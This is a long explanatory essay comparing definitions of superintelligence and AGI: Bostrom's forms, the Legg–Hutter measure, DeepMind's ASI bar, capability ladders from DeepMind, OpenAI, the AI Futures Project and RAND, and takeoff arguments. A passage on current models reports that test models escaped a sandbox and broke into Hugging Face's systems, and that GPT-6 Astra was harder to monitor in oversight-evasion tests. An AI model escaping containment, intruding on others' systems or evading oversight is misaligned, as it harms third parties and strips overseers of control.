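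That arithmetic assumes that intellectual output grows with the number of people. Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, ran an online reading group on the book, and one participant disputed the assumption in a comment on her post *Superintelligence 5*. The participant wrote that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, while today's far larger supply of trained composers hasn't produced a thousand Mozarts. The participant also estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and argued that this was because the scientific community can't absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said that the first experiments were fairly simple and each later one was much harder.

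These two explanations have different implications for AI. A collective of programs might absorb new results far better than human scientists do, but if the remaining problems are harder, adding more minds will bring diminishing returns, whether those minds are human or artificial.

Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains it by comparison with animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but all of them have little or no capacity for abstract reasoning. Humans owe much of their advantage to particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Some problems can't be split into parts that can be checked separately. For example, a large group of mediocre writers probably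 couldn't produce *In Search of Lost Time*. Bostrom suspects that only a quality superintelligence, or perhaps a very fast mind, could solve some problems of this kind.

The three forms can overlap. If the inhabitants of MegaEarth coordinated closely enough, they might become something like a single mind. Any of the three forms could also eventually build the other two. None of them implies wisdom. Bostrom imagines, for example, an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects a risk to its own existence and collapses.

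### The advantages of digital minds

Bostrom expects digital minds to have advantages over brains in both software and hardware. The hardware advantages include speed, size and memory. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at around two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. At nerve speeds, a brain can't be much more than 60 centimetres across if every part must be able to get a reply from every other part within a hundredth of a second. An electronic system under the same constraint could be the size of a dwarf planet. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and by one estimate an adult brain stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone.

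These figures compare the speeds of components and don't measure how fast a system thinks. A program may need vastly more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion, so even with switches that are ten million times faster, it may not think ten million times faster.

The advantages of software may matter more. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that people can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned. They can also pause it, back it up, restore it or move it to a better computer. Copies with the same design can share what they learn directly, so one that has mastered a new tax code doesn't have to teach it to the others. These advantages grow with computing power, and biological brains can't scale in the same way.

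Digital machines also have some disadvantages. They may use more energy than analogue machinery like the brain. Genewein and colleagues also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they take in and communicate information so slowly, and that a machine without this bottleneck may never need such models. They reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, though it's unclear whether that is enough.

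### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a scale for ranking minds by intelligence, which none of the above provides. They started with their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent always aims to collect reward, but since the environment determines what earns reward, almost any task fits the framework.

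The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. They can include chance events such as coin tosses.
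- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer counts as wrong on intelligence tests.

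As a toy calculation, suppose only three environments exist. One rewards the agent for pressing the left button, another for switching buttons every turn, and the third for winning at chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

| | Press left | Switch every turn | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, K | 3 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | |
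| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | |
| Reward of a chess engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Reward of a simple learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1281 |
| Reward of a simple learner with a chess engine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1291 |

The learner's score is 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.128, which is roughly 130 times the chess engine's. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. In the last row, perfect chess raises the learner's score by less than 1%, because complex environments have such small weights. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence, such as new medicines, is also complex in this sense and would add little to its score.

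The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, giving simpler environments more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. Then it considers every possible course of future events and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI does best on the weighted average across environments, though a specialist that happens to suit one environment can beat it there.

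Nobody can build it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for something, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Even if K were known, adding up all the possible futures would be impractical. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the same problem makes it hard to turn the measure into a practical test. A tester can only estimate the score by sampling some environments.

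Another difficulty is that K depends on the choice of programming language, though changing the language changes K by at most a constant. In a language with the rules of chess built in, chess might take one bit to describe, and the chess engine in the table would then score about four times as much as the simple learner. Legg and Hutter admit that they have no elegant solution, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but supports the idea of tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

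The measure contributes to a practical definition by treating intelligence as a continuum with a theoretical maximum, on which the human level has no special status. It also gives a reason for the definition to require breadth. But it sets no threshold for superintelligence, and nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human score might not be very high, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Thinking speed also doesn't affect the score, because the environment waits for the agent's move. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would score the same as the person it was copied from, so the measure wouldn't capture Bostrom's speed superintelligence.

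### Google DeepMind's bar

Legg and Hutter both worked on *From AGI to ASI*, which uses their measure as background but defines ASI by comparison with humans. In it, Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all domains. On any one problem, it must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means doing more than 200,000 expert-years of work within a year.

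The definition includes the 2010 condition because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on "what humans can do" keeps rising. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the work. The limit of ten years with 2010 technology is meant to rule that out.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. A pocket calculator meets this standard for long multiplication, because mathematicians can't improve its answers. Meeting it in every domain would probably be much harder than beating the 2010 experts, since people might still improve a powerful AI's results long after it outperformed them on its own. They set this definition aside partly because its name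 is misleading. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to decide what was worth doing.

Genewein and colleagues have no name for a system between their AGI and their ASI, one that performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks but no higher. They say it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence as well. TED-AI, the standard from Kokotajlo's forecasting team, starts at about this level. Bostrom's definition would exclude a system that only matched experts, because it wouldn't greatly exceed them in any field, even though it would be far more capable overall than any one person. A forecast of "superintelligence" could easily refer to this middle level or the much higher one.

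### AlphaFold and a million copies

AlphaFold meets none of these definitions because its skill is limited to protein structures. Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name.

A million copies of a human-level AI are much harder to classify. Bostrom's category of collective superintelligence allows for something like this, and Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as a single system. But a million minds working at human speed are comparable to the population of a large city, which people don't generally call superintelligent. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that companies qualify only in a limited sense, since Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

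Whether a million copies of a human-level AI would pass DeepMind's test depends on what "human-level" means. If the AI matches the median adult, the copies would probably fail, because none of them would have the talent of the gifted physicists found among a million people. The copies could study, and once one had learned physics the others could have its knowledge too, but they would all have the same limits of talent.

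If the AI is at expert level in everything, a million copies can do a million expert-years of work in a year, five times what the test requires with 20,000 experts. They would pass the test on problems that divide into separate parts. On problems where each step depends on the last, extra copies help very little, and the AI would have to think faster or better. In Grace's example, someone who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one. Copies also have the same blind spots, so a million of them might confidently agree on a mistake that a mixed group of humans would catch.

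The unnamed middle level may be closer to DeepMind's ASI than it looks, because the gap depends partly on how many copies of a system someone can afford to run and how well the work can be divided among them.

### The mathematics results of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can in the forced case, where something outside the fluid pushes on it. The paper includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*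 (2026), an unreleased model did the work in 88 hours, using 10,000 AI agents. One agent would need about a century of non-stop work to match those hours.

The other result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n^3 steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25, and Shpilka (2026) soon wrote up an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. For grids with 10,000 rows, the main term falls from a trillion steps to a billion, although large constant factors can cancel this gain in practice. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and a computer has checked part of it. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4,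 OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, which would have made multiplying matrices almost as fast as writing them down.

One would normally expect this output from a whole research field over many years. It's plausible that OpenAI's systems did better on these problems than DeepMind's hypothetical 20,000 experts would have. Nobody can be sure, because no group of that size has ever spent ten years on a single mathematical question. DeepMind's test also requires a system to succeed "reliably", and a few solved problems aren't enough to establish a success rate.

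Even if the systems would qualify in mathematics, field-scale output in one domain doesn't make them superintelligent under any of the definitions above, which all require breadth. Genewein and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes proof as an achievement of today's AI that may become cheap for everyone within years. Current models are still uneven. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is far weaker at office work than at mathematics.

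Mathematics is a far broader field than protein folding, and much of science depends on it, so these results are much more significant than another AlphaFold. But mathematics also suits AI collectives unusually well. Bostrom expected collective intelligence to do best on problems whose parts different workers can solve and check independently, and few kinds of intellectual work are easier to check than a proof in Lean. Ten thousand agents can each try a different idea and throw away the failures. A diplomat or the head of a company can't do that, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI can do those jobs than the difficulty of mathematics suggests.

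### What a superintelligence couldn't do

OpenAI's November proof rules out any general method for multiplying matrices with an exponent below 9/4, so even a superintelligence couldn't find one. Results of this kind belong to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They often concern the worst case, though, and a good approximation may take much less computation. Logic imposes stricter limits. No machine can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and the same obstacle makes AIXI impossible to compute.

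Physics limits any mind made of matter. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, even a light-speed message to the far side of the Earth would seem to take about 18 hours, so Bostrom expects such minds to live close together, perhaps in the same building.

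The speed of events in the outside world also limits what a faster mind can do. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments take real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough, which is difficult for living bodies and economies. If doctors need to know whether patients are alive five years after a treatment, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would still have to wait five years for the result. It would experience the wait as 50,000 years and could use the time to design better experiments.

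Another consideration is data efficiency, or how much a mind can learn from a given amount of evidence. The theory behind AIXI describes the learner that does best on average across all computable environments, and even that learner makes mistakes before it has seen enough evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 55% of the time. Telling which, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 1,000 tosses. A superintelligence can't get more information from the tosses than they contain, though it might learn more from other evidence, such as the coin's shape.

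These limits are real but mostly very distant, and they are little help in predicting the things people hope for or fear. Genewein and colleagues could not tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

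## The stages assumed between narrow AI and superintelligence

People who track AI progress have divided the distance between narrow AI and superintelligence into smaller steps. Google DeepMind ranks AI systems by the share of people they outperform, and OpenAI ranks them by the kind of work they can do. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting team, mostly ranks them by how much of AI research they can take over. RAND tracks what happens to a capability once it exists. Because these scales measure different things, a system's place on one is often a poor guide to its place on another.

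### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues took the idea of levels from the car industry, which grades self-driving cars by how much of the driving they do. They place every system on a grid by its performance level, from 0 to 5, and by whether it is narrow or general.

Level 0 means no AI. The narrow example is a calculator, and the general example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. A Level 1 (Emerging) system is about as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better. The next three thresholds are percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for Level 2 (Competent), the 90th for Level 3 (Expert) and the 99th for Level 4 (Exceptional, formerly Virtuoso). A Level 5 (Superhuman) system outperforms everyone.

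Narrow systems have long existed at every level. Siri is Competent, the grammar checker Grammarly is Expert, Deep Blue is Exceptional and Stockfish is Superhuman. In 2023, Morris and colleagues could place no general system above Level 1. A Superhuman narrow system such as Stockfish therefore isn't one step short of AGI, because it would have to become general, and no further improvement at chess would achieve that.

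A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 fits most existing definitions of AGI, but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Level 4, so two people who both say "AGI" may mean systems two levels apart. Level 5 in the general column is superintelligence, which requires outperforming every individual human. *From AGI to ASI* sets a much higher bar, outperforming a huge team of experts, even though Shane Legg worked on both papers.

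The levels measure what a system can do under good conditions. For example, Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but suspect that it was only Competent in practice because most people couldn't write good enough prompts.

Morris and colleagues also have a separate scale for autonomy, since a capable system doesn't have to work alone. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool that handles minor sub-tasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3 it is a collaborator on equal terms with a person. At level 4 the AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some of the sub-tasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent, which Morris and colleagues thought would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

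An AI system that performs better can be given more autonomy, but people can still choose to give it less. For example, someone learning to drive should do the driving even in a car that could drive itself.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented its own ladder to employees in July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* gives most of the thresholds, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the short descriptions from a company document:

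1. Chatbots can converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person who has a doctorate but no tools.
3. Agents can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators can come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organisation.

At the time, OpenAI's leaders placed their systems at the first level, close to the second. The scale was unfinished, and they planned to ask staff, investors and the board for comments on it.

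DeepMind's levels require increasingly good performance on the same broad set of tasks, while each of OpenAI's requires a new kind of activity. That makes OpenAI's levels easier to picture but harder to apply. The document that Axios quotes describes Innovators as AI that "can aid in invention", which is a far weaker requirement than coming up with innovations and one that plenty of laboratory software meets. The fifth level refers to the work of an organisation but doesn't specify what kind, though organisations do very different work. Axios suspected AI companies of replacing one set of vague terms with another.

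Axios also wrote that neither company's five levels mention AI acting on its own initiative. That is true of DeepMind's performance levels, but Axios overlooked the autonomy scale in the same paper.

Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence would go on OpenAI's scale. It has no obvious place, since a typical company isn't superintelligent. The scale may stop short of superintelligence, or Level 5 may cover everything from the capabilities of a small firm to those far beyond any human institution.

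### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Kokotajlo's team has mostly replaced the term "AGI" with narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines five of them, mainly by what would happen if someone placed the AI in the present day.

An automated coder is an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Using no more than 5% of the company's computing power, it must let the company progress as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.

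A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's AI research. This takes research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The AI's taste must match that of a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher, so despite its name it doesn't have to surpass the best human there. It gets 1% of the company's computing power for this work and must also qualify as an automated coder.

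A superintelligent AI researcher must exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best researcher exceeds the median one. The team measures these gaps in standard deviations, a unit of how far something lies from the middle of a group. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, which is roughly one researcher in 740, the AI must be another 6 above that, or 9 in all. On a normal bell curve, only about one researcher in nine quintillion would be that good, so the team suggests imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths.

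The fourth milestone is TED-AI, which matches the top human experts. The team defines this more precisely as being able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

For superintelligence, the team applies the same double gap to those jobs, but measures it from the median professional to the best human. This puts a number on Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but it would be very hard to check, because a curve fitted to real professionals doesn't show what someone at 9 standard deviations could do. The team also admits that its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the last two milestones have a weaker basis than the first three.

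METR is a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it doesn't separate the first two milestones, the automated coder and the superhuman researcher. The two milestones are the same if coding and research taste improve together. But if coding improves faster, an AI company could have unlimited programming labour and still depend on a few people to decide what to try.

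### Capability, deployment and transformative AI

The ladders from DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project describe what a system can do, while Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND report, describe what happens to a capability over time. First it exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. Then it comes into use in popular products or ordinary work. Finally it starts to change society, with measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

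An AI that can do everything an accountant does might exist for a year before its developer sells it, and accounting firms might use it for several more years before it shows up in employment statistics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Morris and colleagues leave deployment out of their levels because a system that could replace workers might sit unused for legal or social reasons, and they don't think this should affect whether it counts as AGI. That is reasonable for a measure of ability, but governments also need to know when to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. Policies on jobs and education can follow the economic effects, which leave more time to react.

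Transformative AI belongs at the end of RAND's sequence. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean that the economy grows ten times faster, or that AI automates a large share of mental work. If growth in the world economy rose from 3% to 30% a year, the time it takes to double would fall from about 23 years to less than three.

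Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so an AI can't qualify through its abilities alone. If a company built a TED-AI, decided that it was dangerous and left it switched off, the company would have AGI by most definitions but not transformative AI, because nothing would have changed. Narrow systems could also transform society together without any of them being AGI. For example, one might design cheap power stations, another might run factories and a third might discover drugs.

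*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* argues that being useful for many purposes isn't enough for a technology to change society. It must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead people to invent other things that work with it. Electric light was useful by itself, but much of electricity's effect came from motors, refrigerators and radios.

Forecasts often blur this distinction. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report for Open Philanthropy was officially about transformative AI, but the AI Futures Project describes its method as estimating how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and when that much would be available. This gives a date for a capability, while the revolution would come later, at a time that depends on how people use that capability.

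### How the ladders line up

In the table below, "loose" marks rungs that resemble the description without really matching it.

| What the AI does | Levels of AGI | OpenAI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles many subjects, mostly without skill | 1, Emerging | 1, Chatbots (loose) | None |
| Matches skilled people at most mental tasks | 2, Competent, and 3, Expert | 2, Reasoners (loose) | None |
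| Works alone for days | None | 3, Agents | None |
| Replaces an AI company's programmers | None | None | Automated coder |
| Does original research | None | 4, Innovators | Superhuman AI researcher (loose) |
| Far outdoes the best AI researchers | None | None | Superintelligent AI researcher |
| Does the work of an organisation | None | 5, Organizations | None |
| Matches the best experts at nearly everything | 4, Exceptional (loose) | None | TED-AI |
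| Outperforms every human at nearly everything | 5, Superhuman | None | Superintelligence (loose) |
| Is in wide use (RAND's second stage) | None | None | None |
| Measurably changes society (RAND's third stage) | None | None | None |

RAND's first stage, the existence of a capability, covers the first nine rows. No row has a stage from all three of the other ladders.

Even the stages that seem to match are poor matches. A Reasoner only needs to solve problems well, while a Competent AGI must also have other abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. An Innovator could work in any field, but the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher might know nothing outside AI. Compared with 10,000 skilled translators, an Exceptional AGI could be worse than nearly all of the top 100 (the top 1%), while a TED-AI would have to match the best one. "Superintelligence" also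 means different things on two of the ladders. DeepMind's version only has to beat the best human, while the AI Futures Project's must do so by an enormous margin.

### Do the rungs come in order?

In some of these schemes, AI must reach the lower levels first only because the definitions require it. In OpenAI's, AI could reach a higher level before a lower one, although ranking the levels suggests a fixed order.

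A system can't be Exceptional (top 1%) on DeepMind's scale without also being Competent (top half), but it can pass through the levels too fast for them to serve as warnings. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and a system must reach a level on 90 of them to be rated at that level, a threshold Morris and colleagues give as an example, not a fixed rule. A system that is superhuman at 89 tasks and unskilled at 11 would count as Emerging, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023. If it then became superhuman at one more task, it would go straight to superintelligence. This case is extreme, but it shows how weakness at a single task could hide almost all of a system's progress.

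Morris and colleagues recognize that progress may be uneven. They think a system that learns how to learn new skills may reach the next level much faster. They also worry that an AI could acquire skills in a dangerous order, for example by becoming very good at chemical engineering before it has sound ethical judgment.

The AI Futures Project puts the automated coder before the superhuman researcher by requiring the researcher to be able to code. The underlying skills may arrive in a different order. In a 2026 update from the project, Brendan Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with verifiable answers. The same update still treats the automated coder as a future event. An AI that had better research taste than any human but still needed human programmers would not have reached either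 stage, although it would already be changing how AI research worked.

A system could also meet the exact definition of TED-AI, the fourth milestone, without reaching the second, the superhuman researcher. AI researchers make up far less than 5% of remote workers, so an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs and still be hopeless at AI research. The broader description of TED-AI, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks, is harder to meet without that ability.

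OpenAI's levels have no built-in order. AlphaFold was helping biologists before ChatGPT came out, so if aiding invention is enough for the fourth level, AI reached it in one field before OpenAI released its best-known example of the first. Limiting the levels to general systems excludes AlphaFold, but a general model could still reach the fourth level without the third if it proved new theorems but couldn't reliably handle a week of office administration.

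RAND's order is the most reliable, since a capability must exist before anyone can deploy it. But the order applies only to one capability at a time. Weaker AI could transform society while AGI is still in development, and a secret system could alter the balance of military power without being widely used.

### Where current models stand

Nobody has officially rated GPT-6 Astra on DeepMind's scale. Morris and colleagues never published the set of tasks that a rating would require, and in March 2026 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* still found no clear framework for measuring such progress. Astra is clearly well above most skilled adults at mathematics. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench is harder to interpret, because a benchmark score isn't a percentile. Astra would be Competent at those tasks if the median office worker scored 30% on them, but far below that level if the median were 90%.

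OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more definite. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His claim is at least arguable if he meant Competent AGI. But if he meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, he was claiming Level 4, which would put Astra in the top 1% of skilled adults on most tasks, and its record in long office jobs makes that very hard to believe.

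OpenAI's models are past the first two levels of the company's own scale. Whether they count as Agents depends on how often they have to succeed. Axios lists demonstrations in which Astra filled in a draft tax return, laid out a circuit board and formatted a legal contract while doing other jobs. But even at a 50% success rate, Astra can work alone only for hours, well short of several days of reliable work.

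In mathematics, OpenAI's systems rank much higher. Astra helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, and the unreleased model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem surely counts as an Innovator. That project also kept thousands of agents working for more than three days, so it passed the test for Agents and looked a bit like a research organisation. The same company's AI is therefore at Level 4 or even 5 in mathematics but between 2 and 3 in ordinary office work, and an average level would not describe its ability in either.

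Recent OpenAI models can clearly act alone, but not yet in the trustworthy way that the top level of the autonomy scale requires. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent acts as people want without constant supervision and knows when to consult them. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than before in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

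At the time of the 2026 update, AI models had not reached the AI Futures Project's first stage, the automated coder. The team now describes this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made those engineers about twice as fast, and that the milestone corresponds to a speedup of about 20 times.

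Both numbers are uncertain. The update cites a METR study that found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an average speedup of 4 times, which Kokotajlo's team suspects was too optimistic. The true figure has probably risen since then because newer models have come out, but even the Anthropic employees' estimate was only a fifth of the speedup an automated coder would need.

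RAND's stages have to be applied to one capability at a time. Conversation and programming help are already in wide use, while the Navier–Stokes model was still at the first stage when OpenAI announced the proof. By the usual economic measure, transformative AI hasn't arrived, since economic growth hasn't accelerated anywhere near tenfold.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the speed at which AI moves through these stages matters less than forecasters suppose. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society at roughly the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies. They consider electricity a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reason that, however good an invention is, it takes a long time for people to turn it into useful products and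 for organisations to then change how they work.

Electricity is the standard example. According to research cited by Sarma and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot and changes nothing else may be making the same mistake.

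If this is right, an AI could reach TED-AI or beyond and leave most people's working lives much the same for years. The stages would still be real achievements, but poor predictors of when society would change.

One reply is that software spreads much faster than electric motors did. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that companies can deliver AI over the internet almost instantly. User growth is limited evidence, though, because opening an account is far easier than reorganising an insurance company. Revenue is somewhat better evidence, since customers presumably expect something for their money. The AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the team expected this to slow. But factory owners also paid for electric motors long before they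 got the full benefit, so fast-growing sales are compatible with a long delay.

A better reply is that AI might do much of the work of adoption itself. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems could shorten the gaps between RAND's stages by helping with their own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI that could do research could also write the software that connects it to an insurer's old records, test the new system and plan the reorganisation.

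How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose an industry would normally need 20 years to adopt AI: 12 years of technical work, then 8 years of waiting for laws to change, contracts to expire and staff to trust the system. If AI did the technical work ten times as fast, adoption would take about 9 years. Even if the technical work took no time, the 8 years of waiting would remain. New companies might avoid some of that wait by building around AI from the start and taking customers from existing companies, but they would still need licences, and a new drug would still need trials.

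The AI Futures Project's forecasters put more weight on automation than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Eli Lifland accepts that automating chip production and the wider economy takes longer than automating software research, but thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. In their current forecasts, the team also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government intervenes to slow it down, so their dates apply to a world with fewer of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

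The two views conflict least over AI research. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research without persuading customers, retraining doctors or waiting for a regulator, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily delay the automated coder or the superhuman researcher. Slow adoption would matter a great deal after that, because a company with thousands of superhuman researchers could still have to wait for others to build its chips, approve its medicines and connect its data centres to the grid.

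## Whether and how fast general AI would lead to superintelligence

Most arguments that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence start from how fast an AI company could use discoveries made by its artificial researchers to build its next model. Forecasters call the period between AGI and superintelligence "takeoff" and describe it by its length and abruptness. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

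### The argument as a set of premises

The philosopher David Chalmers divided Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into steps, which forces an opponent to choose one to reject. With "AGI" in place of his plain "AI", the argument in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, runs:

1. There will be AGI, at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AGI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
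3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence.

He uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for AGI itself to arrive. He sets aside what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban, which would stop capable designers from designing. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

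Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AGI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Still, in 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Even critics of the argument now often grant the premise that AGI will arrive.

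The step from AGI to superintelligence depends on how people build AGI. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but improving the process doesn't make them cleverer. Making a brain emulation more exact also stops making it cleverer beyond a certain point. Machine learning, which produced today's AI, is more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

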